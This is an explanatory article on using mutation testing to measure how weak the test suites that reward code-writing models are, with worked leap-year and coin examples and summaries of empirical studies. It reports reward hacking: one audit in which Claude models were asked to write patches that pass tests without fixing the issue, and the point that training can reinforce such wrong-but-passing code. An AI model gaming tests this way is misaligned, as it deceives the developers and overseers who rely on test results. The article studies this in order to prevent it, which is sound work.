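# Mutation testing of the test suites that reward code-writing models

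## Test-based rewards and how planted faults measure them

Mutation testing measures how thorough a set of software tests is. A tool takes a program that already passes the tests, makes many copies of it and puts one small fault into each copy, for example by turning a plus sign into a minus sign. It then runs the tests on every copy. If many of the faulty copies pass, the tests would probably miss similar mistakes in real code. Programmers have known about the technique since the 1970s and have mostly applied it to the tests for their own software.

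Tests are now also used to train language models to write code. In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) produces attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters to make attempts with a high reward more likely. When the task is to write a program, the reward usually comes from running tests. A weak test suite lets some faulty programs pass, and training can then make the model more likely to write such programs. The people who assemble the tasks therefore need to know how weak the tests are, preferably before spending money on training.

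### From passing tests to a reward

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a teaching version of a test-based reward in about twenty lines of Python. The function writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, starts a standard test runner, and returns 1.0 if the runner exits without an error and 0.0 otherwise. A program still running after three seconds also gets 0.0.

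Larger tasks start from a real code repository and an issue, meaning a bug report or a feature request, and the model must produce a patch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of such tasks from GitHub. They write the reward of a patch $p$ on a task $\tau$ as

$$R_\tau(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all hidden tests pass after applying } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

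The hidden tests come from the developers' change that resolved the issue, and that change serves as the reference solution. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code ("fail-to-pass"). Others already pass and must keep passing ("pass-to-pass"), which guards against patches that break working code. The model has access to the issue and the repository but not the tests. In the open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), the environment copies the tests in only after the model has finished and gives no reward for partial success.

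Some setups reward partial success. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a method for training teams of models, uses the fraction of tests that the submitted program passes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) favours this form because a score of 0.6 carries more information than a bare failure. Under such a reward, a wrong program that passes nine out of ten tests receives 0.9 by design. An all-or-nothing reward makes the suite's mistakes easier to define and count, because each program either passes the whole suite or fails.

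What happens to the reward next depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of $G$ programs for the same task and the algorithm compares each program's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the $G$ rewards, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage $A_i$ raises the probability of program $i$, and a negative one lowers it. If all the programs pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that step. The formula uses only the rewards, whether or not the programs are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, therefore concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever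 the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

### The suite as a classifier

A reward test suite sorts programs into those that pass and those that fail, and it can go wrong in both directions. A false positive is a wrong program that the suite accepts. A false negative is a correct program that the suite rejects. If $r^*$ is the reward that a perfect judge would give and $\tilde r$ the reward that the suite gives, Gupta and Joshi's two error rates are

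$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, shows how much work it takes to estimate these rates directly. It collected more than 30,000 solutions by human contestants, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem, and recruited 67 experienced competitors to write tests aimed at the incorrect ones. The final tests passed every correct solution in the collection and failed every incorrect one. This result covers only the collected solutions, so it is weak evidence for problems with few collected mistakes. For this reason, a further team of experts reviewed the tests by hand.

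Training sets are rarely checked this carefully. Usually the only check before a task is added is that the reference solution passes the tests and the original code fails them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this shows the reward is attainable, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do. Neither is true in SWE-Gym. They had two language models examine the assertions in its fail-to-pass tests, and counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that they had run. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. One such test relied on a private method that the issue never mentions.

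The same audit found that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were false positives, or wrong patches that passed, and another 37.3% remained undetermined. One false positive, for the data library pandas, passed every original test while ignoring one of the function's arguments. The 26.1% is a rough figure. The counting rule misses incomplete fixes, which makes it too low, but when two of the audit's authors checked 15 of the supposed false positives blind, one judged only 10 to be wrong and the other only 12.

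A false positive rate also depends on where the wrong programs come from. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests of 49 repository tasks without solving the issue. With Claude Sonnet 4, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests in 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same tests, the share was 57.8%.

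*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is more optimistic, arguing that the reward has no noise because test results are deterministic, and that a model cannot fool a suite if the tests are well written. Test results are mostly deterministic, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, observes that a suite which accepts a wrong program once accepts it every time, so the error does not average out over training as random noise would. The second claim depends almost entirely on its condition, and MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, averages only 3.1 tests per task, compared with 105.4 in the extended version, MBPP+. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the weaker claim that passing the tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Passing is not even necessary where a test is over-strict, meaning that it checks details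 of the reference solution that the task does not require.

An auditor needs wrong programs to measure false positives. Contest sites have thousands of them, but many other tasks come with only one reference solution.

### Planting faults in the reference solution

Mutation testing makes the wrong programs by changing the one correct program. Richard Lipton proposed the idea in a class term paper in 1971, according to *Mutation 2000* (Offutt and Untch). Researchers usually cite *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) as the start of the field. It argued that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. In the paper's procedure, as Cummings (2019) summarises it in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, the programmer makes single changes to the source code, and whenever a changed program passes all the tests, adds a test that tells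 it apart from the original.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states exactly when a set of test inputs $D$ is good enough for a program $P$, given a set $\Phi$ of programs close to $P$. $P$ must give the right output on all of $D$, and every program in $\Phi$ must either compute the same function as $P$ or give a different output from $P$ on at least one input in $D$. The tests then rule out every program in $\Phi$ that behaves differently from $P$. They don't necessarily rule out programs outside $\Phi$, so the strength of the tests depends heavily on which programs $\Phi$ includes.

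The vocabulary that grew up around this is simple. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with a deliberate change, usually a small one. A mutation operator is a fixed rule for making such changes, such as "replace `and` with `or`". A test kills a mutant if it fails on it, and a mutant survives if every test in the suite passes on it. Some mutants behave like the reference solution on every valid input, so that no correct test can kill them; these are equivalent mutants, and the standard score leaves them out:

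$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{mutants known to be equivalent}}$$

The raw score divides by all mutants instead. Course notes from the University of Washington use this simpler version, in which a suite that kills 65 of 100 mutants scores 0.65.

In practice, the tester first runs the tests on the original program to confirm that they pass, then generates the mutants and runs the tests on each one, discarding a mutant as soon as one test kills it. The survivors show where the suite is weak, so the tester studies them, writes new tests and repeats the process. Offutt and Untch describe this for a programmer who is still looking for bugs in the original program, whereas someone auditing a reward assumes the original is correct and evaluates the suite. The auditor also needs a slightly stricter definition of a kill. In classical accounts, a mutant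 is dead when its output differs from the original's, but a reward depends only on whether the tests pass. A mutant whose output changes in a way that no assertion checks would earn full reward, so it has to count as a survivor.

Code coverage, the more familiar measure of a test suite, records only whether a line ran. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if its input gives the same result with or without the fault. Mutation testing compares results instead. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, describes the tester as recording the outputs of the original program and its mutants rather than observing which statements ran.

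All of this concerns only false positives. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message may raise the mutation score by killing a few extra mutants, even while it rejects half of the correct programs a policy writes.

Related work also uses the word "mutation" in a different sense. Some projects mutate test inputs rather than programs, randomly altering existing inputs to get more tests. AetherCode describes the suites of CodeContests and EvalPlus (the project behind MBPP+) this way and calls the method naive. Other projects plant bugs to create training tasks. In SWE-smith, a collection that Rajan examined, the model has to repair code with an injected bug, and the reference solution is the injected change in reverse. Planting that bug doesn't show whether the tests would catch others. An older statistical method, error seeding, plants a known number of errors and uses the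 share that testing finds to estimate how many real errors remain, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from tagged fish. Acree (1980), in *On Mutation*, doubted that this works, since real errors cluster and depend on one another.

### A worked example: leap years

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a year `y` and returns whether it is a leap year. Every fourth year is one, except for century years, unless the century year is divisible by 400. The reference solution returns

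`(y%4==0 and y%100!=0) or y%400==0`

where `%` gives the remainder of a division. Eight mutants, A to H, each change one thing. The table shows which of four tests kills which mutant; each test calls the function with one year and checks the answer.

| Mutant | Change to the reference solution | 2024 (leap) | 2023 (not leap) | 1900 (not leap) | 2000 (leap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `and` becomes `or` | | kills | kills | |
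| B | the last clause, `or y%400==0`, disappears | | | | kills |
| C | `y%100!=0` becomes `True` | | | kills | |
| D | `400` becomes `800` | | | | kills |
| E | the outer `or` becomes an exclusive or | | | | |
| F | `y%4==0` becomes `True` | | kills | | |
| G | `y%400==0` becomes `y%400<=0` | | | | |
| H | `y%4==0` becomes `y%4!=0` | kills | kills | | |

A suite with the two most obvious tests, 2024 and 2023, kills A, F and H, for a raw score of 3/8. Adding 1900 kills only one more, C, which raises the score to 4/8. Adding 2000 kills B and D, which raises it to 6/8. Line coverage is 100% throughout, because the function has a single line and the first test executes it.

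By disabling the check `y%100!=0`, mutant C reduces the whole expression to `y%4==0`, the rule that every fourth year is a leap year. A person or a model could easily make this mistake without any planting. If a policy writes eight programs for the task, of which three are correct, three use the every-fourth-year rule and two crash, then six programs earn reward 1 under the suite {2024, 2023}. GRPO gives each of the six an advantage of about +0.58, so it reinforces the wrong rule as much as the right one. With 1900 added to the suite, only the three correct programs pass. Their advantage rises to about +1.29, and that of the every-fourth-year programs falls to about −0.77, which pushes the policy away from the mistake.

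A test suite can also get weaker without its score falling. Removing the 2024 test leaves the score at 6/8, because the only mutant in the table that 2024 kills is H, and 2023 kills H too. But the remaining suite, {2023, 1900, 2000}, accepts the program `y%400==0`, which gets 2024 and nearly every other leap year wrong. The score doesn't reflect this because none of the eight mutants resembles that program. The six kills also aren't six separate pieces of evidence, since any year that kills F also kills H.

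E and G survive all four tests. Testing a fifth year might kill them, in which case the suite has a gap that the policy may find, but it's also possible that no year can. The kill table is the same in either case, so the full suite's mutation score could be 6/8, 6/7 or 6/6, depending on whether both, one or neither of them can be killed.

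## Why small planted faults might stand for real ones

The leap-year mutants matter to an auditor only as stand-ins for the wrong programs that a policy will submit. A suite could kill every planted fault and still reward those programs. The 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward rests on two assumptions that would make this unlikely.

*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, describes the competent programmer hypothesis as the idea that programmers tend to write programs close to a correct version, so a few small changes to the code would repair them. A second hypothesis, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch more complex ones.

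Budd and colleagues made both ideas precise. Let $\Phi$ again be the set of programs close to a program $P$, and let $\mu$, the set of mutants, be a much smaller subset of $\Phi$. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either $P$ or some program in $\Phi$ is correct. The coupling effect is that tests that distinguish $P$ from every non-equivalent program in $\mu$ also distinguish it from every non-equivalent program in $\Phi$. An auditor has to reverse the competent programmer hypothesis, taking $P$ to be the reference solution and assuming that the wrong programs lie close to it.

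The coupling effect has been proved for some very restricted kinds of program, such as decision tables. A decision table is a list of rules, each of which requires "yes", "no" or "don't care" for every condition and triggers some actions when those requirements are met. Budd and colleagues make mutants by changing one "don't care" to "yes" or "no". If no two rules trigger the same actions, and a few milder assumptions hold, tests that kill all these mutants distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The theorem fails if two rules can trigger the same actions. Budd and colleagues show this with two different tables that agree on tests that kill every mutant of one of them.

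Ordinary programming languages have no such theorem. Jeff Offutt, who ran the best-known experiments, therefore weakened "all" to "a high percentage" and split the coupling effect into two claims. A simple mutant has one change and a complex mutant has more than one. The mutation coupling effect is the claim that tests which detect all simple mutants also detect a large percentage of complex mutants. The general coupling effect is the same claim about faults of any origin. Evidence for the mutation version doesn't necessarily support the general one, because a complex mutant combines several planted changes and a real mistake may not have that structure.

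### Planting two or three faults at once

In the first experiment, on a small program called FIND, Lipton and Sayward found that tests good enough for single-change mutants were also good enough for samples of mutants with two, three and four changes. Offutt's experiments, published in 1992, added two more programs, MID and TRITYP, and used every possible pair of changes instead of a sample. According to Jia and Harman, tests written to kill the single-change mutants killed over 99% of those with two or three changes. Bybro (2003), in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs*, reports that one program, which classifies triangles, had 951 single-change mutants and 350,982 two-change mutants, and that the tests killed all but ten of the two-change mutants.

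The figure of ten out of 350,982 applies to tests that already killed every killable single-change mutant, and few reward test suites are that thorough. Bybro adds that nobody knows whether mutants with several changes accurately model complex faults. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that two faults the tests catch separately rarely cancel each other out.

### How two faults can hide each other

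Faults do sometimes cancel out, as in the leap-year function. Mutant H replaces `y%4==0` with `y%4!=0`, and a new mutant, J, replaces `y%100!=0` with `y%100==0`. The table shows how the two mutants do on the four tests, separately and combined.

| Program | 2023 | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| J alone | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| H and J together | right | right | right | wrong |

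The suite {2023, 1900, 2000} kills H and J separately but accepts the program that contains both. No year is divisible by 100 without being divisible by 4, so the first half of the combined condition is never true and only `y%400==0` remains. This is the program that passed the same suite earlier, after the removal of the 2024 test. Replacing `y%4==0` with `False` has the same effect in a single change. Of the four tests, only 2024 kills that mutant, so trying it would have exposed the gap. Whether coupling holds therefore depends on the choice of mutation operators, as Bybro also stresses.

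Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) proved that this kind of cancellation can't happen for some important classes of fault in Boolean expressions with a restricted set of operators, but the pair above shows that it can happen for other faults.

K. S. How Tai Wah estimated how often combined faults get past tests that catch each fault alone. His model treats a program as a chain of $q$ functions, each a one-to-one mapping of the same set of $n$ values onto itself. Each fault sits in its own function, and any function is equally likely to replace the correct one. If $q$ is much smaller than $n$, the chance that a combined fault gets past the tests is about $1/n$ for one test and $1/n^2$ for two. Coupling weakens as the chain gets longer. How Tai Wah also found that minimizing a test set increases the risk that faults mask each other, so several tests that each catch many faults are safer than one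 test per fault.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, object that real mistakes are not drawn evenly from all functions. A faulty quicksort is far more likely to have a small bug than to be a random shuffle. Their own theory drops the requirement that inputs and outputs come from the same set, and needs only two functions. Suppose the program computes $h(g(i))$, where $h$ takes $m$ possible inputs to $n$ possible outputs. A fault turns $g$ into $g_a$, and the test input $i_0$ catches it. A further fault turns $h$ into $h_b$. The test now passes only if

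$$h_b(g_a(i_0)) = h(g(i_0)).$$

There are $n^m$ functions that could take the place of $h$. The equation fixes the output for one input and leaves the other $m-1$ free, so $n^{m-1}$ of them satisfy it. If all are equally likely, the chance of masking is $n^{m-1}/n^m = 1/n$, and the test still catches the combined fault with probability

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Unlike in Wah's model, this probability doesn't fall as programs grow, but it depends heavily on the output. For a function that returns a large integer, masking should almost never happen. A function that returns true or false has $n = 2$, so masking should hide the fault from a single test half the time. In the table, H and J have four failures between them when tested alone, and two of those disappear when the faults are combined. This fits the formula, although four cases are weak evidence. The argument is therefore weakest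 for tasks with a yes-or-no answer, unless each test checks many answers at once.

The calculation still assumes that all replacements for $h$ are equally likely. Gopinath and colleagues argue that a slightly faulty $h$ would usually leave a wrong value wrong, but they couldn't put a probability on this. The theory also excludes faults that can't be separated into two functions, such as a swap, `x,y = y,x`, mistakenly written as `x,y = x,y`. The faulty version differs in two places, but it can't be split into two consecutive steps with one fault in each. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new fault, which tests for the parts may not catch.

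To check the theory on real code, Gopinath and colleagues took the latest versions of 25 Java libraries from the Apache Commons project and undid past changes one at a time. They kept the reversals that made at least one test fail and combined them at random into 1,126 pairs. About 99.9% of the tests that caught the separate faults also caught the pair. In the mathematics library, where they combined up to 64 reversals, the figure was 99.0%. The `beanutils` library was a clear exception. Its average number of failing tests per pair fell from 4.8 to 1.6 when the faults were combined.

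They present this as the first confirmation of the general coupling effect. It is good evidence that tests that catch faults individually still catch them in combination. But the "simple" faults were whole reversed changes, many probably larger than any mutant, and the study included only those that already made a test fail. The result doesn't establish that tests written to kill one-token mutants would have caught these faults.

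### How large real faults are

The competent programmer hypothesis is easier to check, since version histories record what programmers changed to fix their bugs. An early study of 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX found that 21% were single-token changes. A token is a unit of program text, such as a name, a number or an operator. *Mutations* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) extended this to more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. It measured the size of a change as the average of the number of tokens it adds and the number it removes.

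A typical change involved three to four tokens in all four languages. In Python, 19% of the changes in bug fixes involved only one token, the size of most traditional mutants, and 80% involved five or fewer. Only about half of the Python bug fixes, and a quarter of those in C, consisted of a single change in one place. Even among these simplest Python fixes, about two thirds of the changes matched no traditional mutation operator. Replacing one binary operator with another, such as a plus sign with a minus sign, is the example in most introductions to the subject, but it accounted for only 0.16%.

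These figures are somewhat noisy because the classifier used to identify bug fixes was right 79% of the time, though its errors probably had little effect, since fixes and other changes were nearly the same size. Version histories also omit mistakes that programmers corrected before committing their code, and these may well be smaller than the recorded ones.

Gopinath and colleagues consider it fairly obvious that the first version of a large program is not close to correct as a whole, but mutation testing needs only a weaker version of the competent programmer hypothesis, that each individual fault is small. Three to four tokens is small by most standards, but it is still more than one, so mutation testing also relies on the coupling effect. They point out that even if tests that kill all one-token mutants also kill 90% of larger mutants, real faults could fall mostly in the other 10%, because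 programmers don't choose their mistakes at random. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) also calls the evidence inconclusive, and proposes checking the hypothesis more directly by searching for a chain of mutation operators that turns the fixed code back into the buggy code.

### Programs written by models

All of these measurements compare a person's faulty program with the same program after repair. A policy that writes a function from scratch has never seen the reference solution, and even its correct programs may share few tokens with it. The competent programmer hypothesis, read backwards to say that wrong programs lie close to the reference, therefore fits such tasks poorly. That reading is more plausible for repository issues, where the policy and the developers start from the same code.

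Whether a mutant can stand for a real fault depends on which inputs each program gets wrong, more than on how much their text differs. Bybro describes an explanation of coupling by Offutt and Hayes based on how much these sets of inputs overlap. In the simplest case, a mutant fails only on inputs where the policy's program also fails, so any test that kills the mutant also rejects the policy's program. For example, the program `y%4==0` is much shorter than the leap-year reference, but it fails on exactly the same years as mutant C, so a test that kills C catches it. Three common kinds of mistake differ greatly in how much their failing inputs overlap with those of mutants.

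Planted faults represent real ones best when the real fault is an omitted case. An auditor mutates the reference, which contains the missing code, so deleting that code reproduces the omission, as in leap-year mutant B. The wrong pandas patch in the SWE-Gym audit, which ignored one of the function's arguments, is another example. A mutant of the reference that ignored the same argument would probably have survived and revealed the gap. Budd and colleagues mutated the faulty program instead. They gave an expert 11 programs with 25 known errors and asked for tests that would kill all the mutants while the faulty program still gave correct results. The expert managed this for 5 of the errors, and 3 of those were missing code (a whole path, a statement and a clause of a condition). This didn't surprise Budd and colleagues, since the method had to guess at something that wasn't in the program.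 Mutating the reference is less suited to code that the policy adds, such as an unnecessary special case, because the reference has nothing there to mutate.

A misread requirement may have no matching mutant. Suppose a task asks for a list of people sorted by surname, with people who share a surname left in their original order. In Python the reference solution can be `sorted(people, key=surname)`, because the built-in sort keeps ties in order. A model that misreads the task might sort the ties by first name. A test with three different surnames in the wrong order kills the mutant that drops the sorting key, but the misread solution still passes. No small change to the reference affects only the ties, because none of its code handles them explicitly.

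Wrong algorithms can defeat coupling even when the reference has plenty to mutate. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of coins that add up to an amount, with a coin of value 1 always available. The reference works upwards from zero:

```python
best = {0: 0}
for a in range(1, amount + 1):
    best[a] = 1 + min(best[a - c] for c in coins if c <= a)
return best[amount]
```

One test checks that a program returns 5 as the smallest number of coins that make 18, using coins of 1, 5 and 10. It kills the mutant that replaces `min` with `max`, which returns 18, and the one that replaces `<=` with `<`, which crashes. It also kills every non-equivalent mutant that swaps one arithmetic or comparison operator for another or shifts a constant by one. But it accepts a program that always takes the largest coin that fits. For coins of 1, 3 and 4 and the amount 6, that program returns 3 (4 +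 1 + 1) when the correct answer is 2 (3 + 3). The test misses this error because the program fails only on unusual sets of coins, while the mutants all fail on ordinary ones.

Invented cases like these show that coupling can fail for the kinds of mistake a model might make, but not how often it does. The false positives in SWE-Gym don't settle this either, because the coupling effect applies only to suites that catch simple faults. Rajan's comparison is more worrying for the theory, because the stronger of two Claude models got wrong patches past the same tests far more often. Both models had instructions to look for such patches, so their programs were nothing like the evenly drawn functions of Wah's model. Training on a reward could push a policy in the same direction without any instruction.

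## Does a higher mutation score mean more real faults caught?

Version histories contain thousands of bugs that developers found and fixed, often with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Researchers have used these bugs to check whether tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. People wrote nearly all of the faulty code, so the results are only indirect evidence about code-writing models.

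An auditor could rely on mutation testing in three ways, and each needs different evidence. An auditor who writes a test to kill a surviving mutant relies on coupling, since the new test is useful only if it also catches some real fault. One who chooses between two suites by their scores relies on ranking, which means that the suite with the higher score catches more real faults. One who takes a score of 0.9 to mean that one wrong program in ten will pass is treating the score as a rate. The evidence is fairly good for coupling, mixed for ranking and poor for treating the score as a rate.

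### Real faults and the mutants that match them

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. For each fault, they separated the bug fix from unrelated edits, leaving two versions of the program that differ only in the fault. Many later studies use this collection, called Defects4J.

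They then compared the developers' own test suite with and without the test that exposes the fault. If mutants stand for real faults, adding that test should kill at least one more mutant. It did for 73% of the faults, but much of this came from code coverage. When the added test ran lines the old suite had not reached, it killed 28 more mutants on average, and the score rose in 94% of cases. When it reached no new lines, it killed only two more on average, and the score rose in 59%. Suites for short functions often run every line already, as the leap-year suite does, so an auditor of such tasks should probably expect a figure closer to 59%.

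Just and colleagues examined the other 95 faults by hand. Stronger versions of existing mutation operators would have covered 25 of them, such as a call to `indexOf` where the programmer needed `lastIndexOf`, or two arguments in the wrong order. Another 7 needed a new operator, for example one that removes a call that escapes special characters in text. For the remaining 63, no obvious operator would work. More than half of these (37) were wrong or oversimplified algorithms, like the program in the previous section that always takes the largest coin. In 7 others, the fix deleted extra code. A few were numerical errors, including a program that tested `u * v == 0` to find out whether either number was zero, although the product of two very small nonzero numbers can also round to zero.

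At Google, developers see surviving mutants during code review. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, studied whether such mutants would have flagged real bugs before anyone fixed them. For 1,502 high-priority bugs in C++, Java, Python and Go, they planted mutants in the lines that the fix later changed. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant survived the tests on the buggy code but was killed by the tests that came with the fix. This was true of 1,043 bugs, or 70%.

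This is reassuringly close to the 73% from Defects4J, given how different the code is. But the median fix affected 46.5 lines, and tests for a change that large may kill some mutants unrelated to the bug. The study also counted only mutants that exist in both the buggy and the fixed code, which biases the result the other way because it leaves out every mutant of code that the fix added. An auditor who mutates a reference solution gets those mutants too.

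Petrović and colleagues also inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs and found no suitable mutation operator for 23 of them. They concluded that mutation testing helps check whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm is the right one.

Both studies measured coupling in the direction that is less useful to an auditor. They started from a test that catches the fault and checked whether it also kills a mutant. An auditor has only the mutant, writes some test that kills it, and hopes that this test will catch real faults as well. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, propose a measure for this direction, which they call probabilistic coupling. For a fault $f$ and a mutant $g$ it is

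$$P(\text{a test catches } f \mid \text{the test kills } g).$$

In the leap-year example, suppose the real fault is the program that treats every fourth year as a leap year, `y%4==0`. Of the four tests, only 1900 catches this fault. It is also the only test that kills mutant C, so C's coupling with the fault is 1. Both 2023 and 1900 kill mutant A, so a test written to kill A has an even chance of catching the fault, which is a coupling of 0.5. The tests 2024 and 2023 kill mutant H, but neither catches the fault, so H's coupling is 0. Most mutants are unrelated to any given fault, so Chen and colleagues use the highest coupling among all the mutants. Across 231 faults from Defects4J, the distribution of these highest values closely matched the distribution of how often suites that kill every killable mutant catch the fault.

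The few mutants that matter can be very good matches. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, compared the set of tests $T_g$ that kill a mutant with the set $T_f$ that catch a real fault, using a measure of overlap called the Ochiai coefficient:

$$\frac{|T_g \cap T_f|}{\sqrt{|T_g|\,|T_f|}}$$

It is 1 if the two sets are the same and 0 if they have no test in common. For mutant A and the every-fourth-year fault, it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. For half of the real faults, the best-matching mutant reached at least 0.9, but only about 1% of all mutants reached 0.5. A test written for a randomly chosen surviving mutant is therefore unlikely to catch any particular fault, while a suite that kills all the mutants has a good chance of catching it.

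### Ranking suites by their scores

A mutation score gives every mutant the same weight, so the irrelevant ones could easily outweigh the few that match a real fault. Just and colleagues checked this with 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 194 of the real faults they studied, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. The suites that caught it had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of these faults, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was usually moderate or strong, and for four of the five programs it was stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and fault detection.

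Papadakis and colleagues objected that this study ignored suite size. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it contains more tests. They combined developers' tests with generated ones into a large pool for each of 231 faults from Defects4J and 68 faults in C programs. From each pool they drew 10,000 random suites of varying size, and then 10,000 more at each of 20 fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but fell to between roughly 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed. Papadakis and colleagues concluded that suite size accounted for a major part of the apparent link.

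A second analysis of the same suites gave more support to mutation testing. Among suites of equal size, it compared the 10% with the highest mutation scores to randomly chosen ones. The difference in how often they caught the fault was statistically significant for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. For those faults, the high-scoring suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

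These two results are compatible if raising the mutation score improves fault detection mostly near the top of the scale. Papadakis and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found this pattern, including a study of four C projects in which score and fault detection were strongly linked only at high scores. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 may then improve fault detection much less than a rise from 0.85 to 0.95.

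### How suite size can create a correlation or hide one

The four leap-year tests can form 15 different suites. This example again treats the every-fourth-year program as the real fault, so a suite catches it only if it contains the 1900 test. The table groups the suites by size and compares how many of the eight mutants they kill.

| Tests in the suite | Number of suites | Suites that catch the fault | Average kills, suites that catch it | Average kills, suites that miss it |
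|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 | none miss it |

Across all 15 suites, the correlation between mutation score and catching the fault is 0.38. Suites that catch the fault kill 4.25 mutants on average, compared with 3.14 for those that miss it. Among suites of the same size, the two averages are equal, so the correlation is zero. The 0.38 arises entirely because larger suites kill more mutants and are also more likely to include 1900.

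The mutants are still useful. Whether a suite kills mutant C perfectly predicts whether it catches this fault, whatever the suite's size. The total score hides this because it also counts kills that have nothing to do with the fault. The 2000 test, for example, adds two kills to a suite but doesn't catch the every-fourth-year program.

Now suppose an auditor has the suite {2024, 2023}, notices that C survives, and adds 1900 to kill it. The larger suite catches the fault because of the year the auditor chose. Only three years in every 400 expose this fault, so a random third year would almost certainly have missed it. Comparing only suites of equal size can't show this benefit of killing C, because killing it took an extra test.

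Chen and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Developers don't set out to write a certain number of tests, but they may write tests to kill mutants and end up with a larger suite that catches more faults. A drop in the correlation when suite size is held fixed is as consistent with this explanation as with the idea that size alone explains the correlation. They add that the number of tests is a poor measure of size, since one test can contain a single check or dozens.

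They also found a statistical problem with the fixed-size experiment. A suite either catches a fault or doesn't, and this limits how strongly the outcome can correlate with a score. If a share $p$ of the suites catch the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\, e^{-z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The limit is about 0.8 when half of the suites catch the fault, and only 0.58 when 90% do. Large random suites often catch a fault nearly every time. If a pool has $N$ tests, of which $K$ catch the fault, a random suite of $n$ tests catches it with probability

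$$p = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

For the Defects4J fault Closure-100, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool caught the fault. A suite made of a random tenth of the pool catches it 91% of the time, so the correlation between mutation score and fault detection can't exceed 0.56 at that size. The observed correlation was 0.31. It was 0.12 for suites with a fifth of the pool, and 0.70 when suite sizes varied between zero and a fifth. Another fault, Chart-24, was caught by 42% of the tests, so every sampled suite of a fixed size caught it and the correlation was recorded as zero.

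For a third fault, Lang-51, the correlation was stronger when suite size was fixed (between 0.57 and 0.70) than when it varied (0.39). This is harder to reconcile with the view that size explains the correlation. Only one test in Lang-51's pool caught the fault.

Chen and colleagues argue convincingly that the low correlations at fixed size are poor evidence that the score carries no information, though this doesn't show that the score ranks suites well. Their own experiment is closer to how people use mutants. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it killed a new mutant or, in a second version, only if it covered new code. Both methods caught more faults than random suites of the same size. Selecting by coverage did at least as well as selecting by mutants until all the code that the tests could reach was covered. The best strategy was to use coverage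 first and mutants afterwards. This is also a sensible way to strengthen a reward test suite, because measuring coverage takes much less computation.

The size objection doesn't apply to comparisons between two runs of the same tests. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a paper on how tests obtain their expected results, points out that a difference in size can't explain a difference between such runs.

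An auditor can also make an existing assertion stricter, without adding tests, and compare the mutation scores before and after. An increase may still come from an over-strict test.

### Suites and mutants from language models

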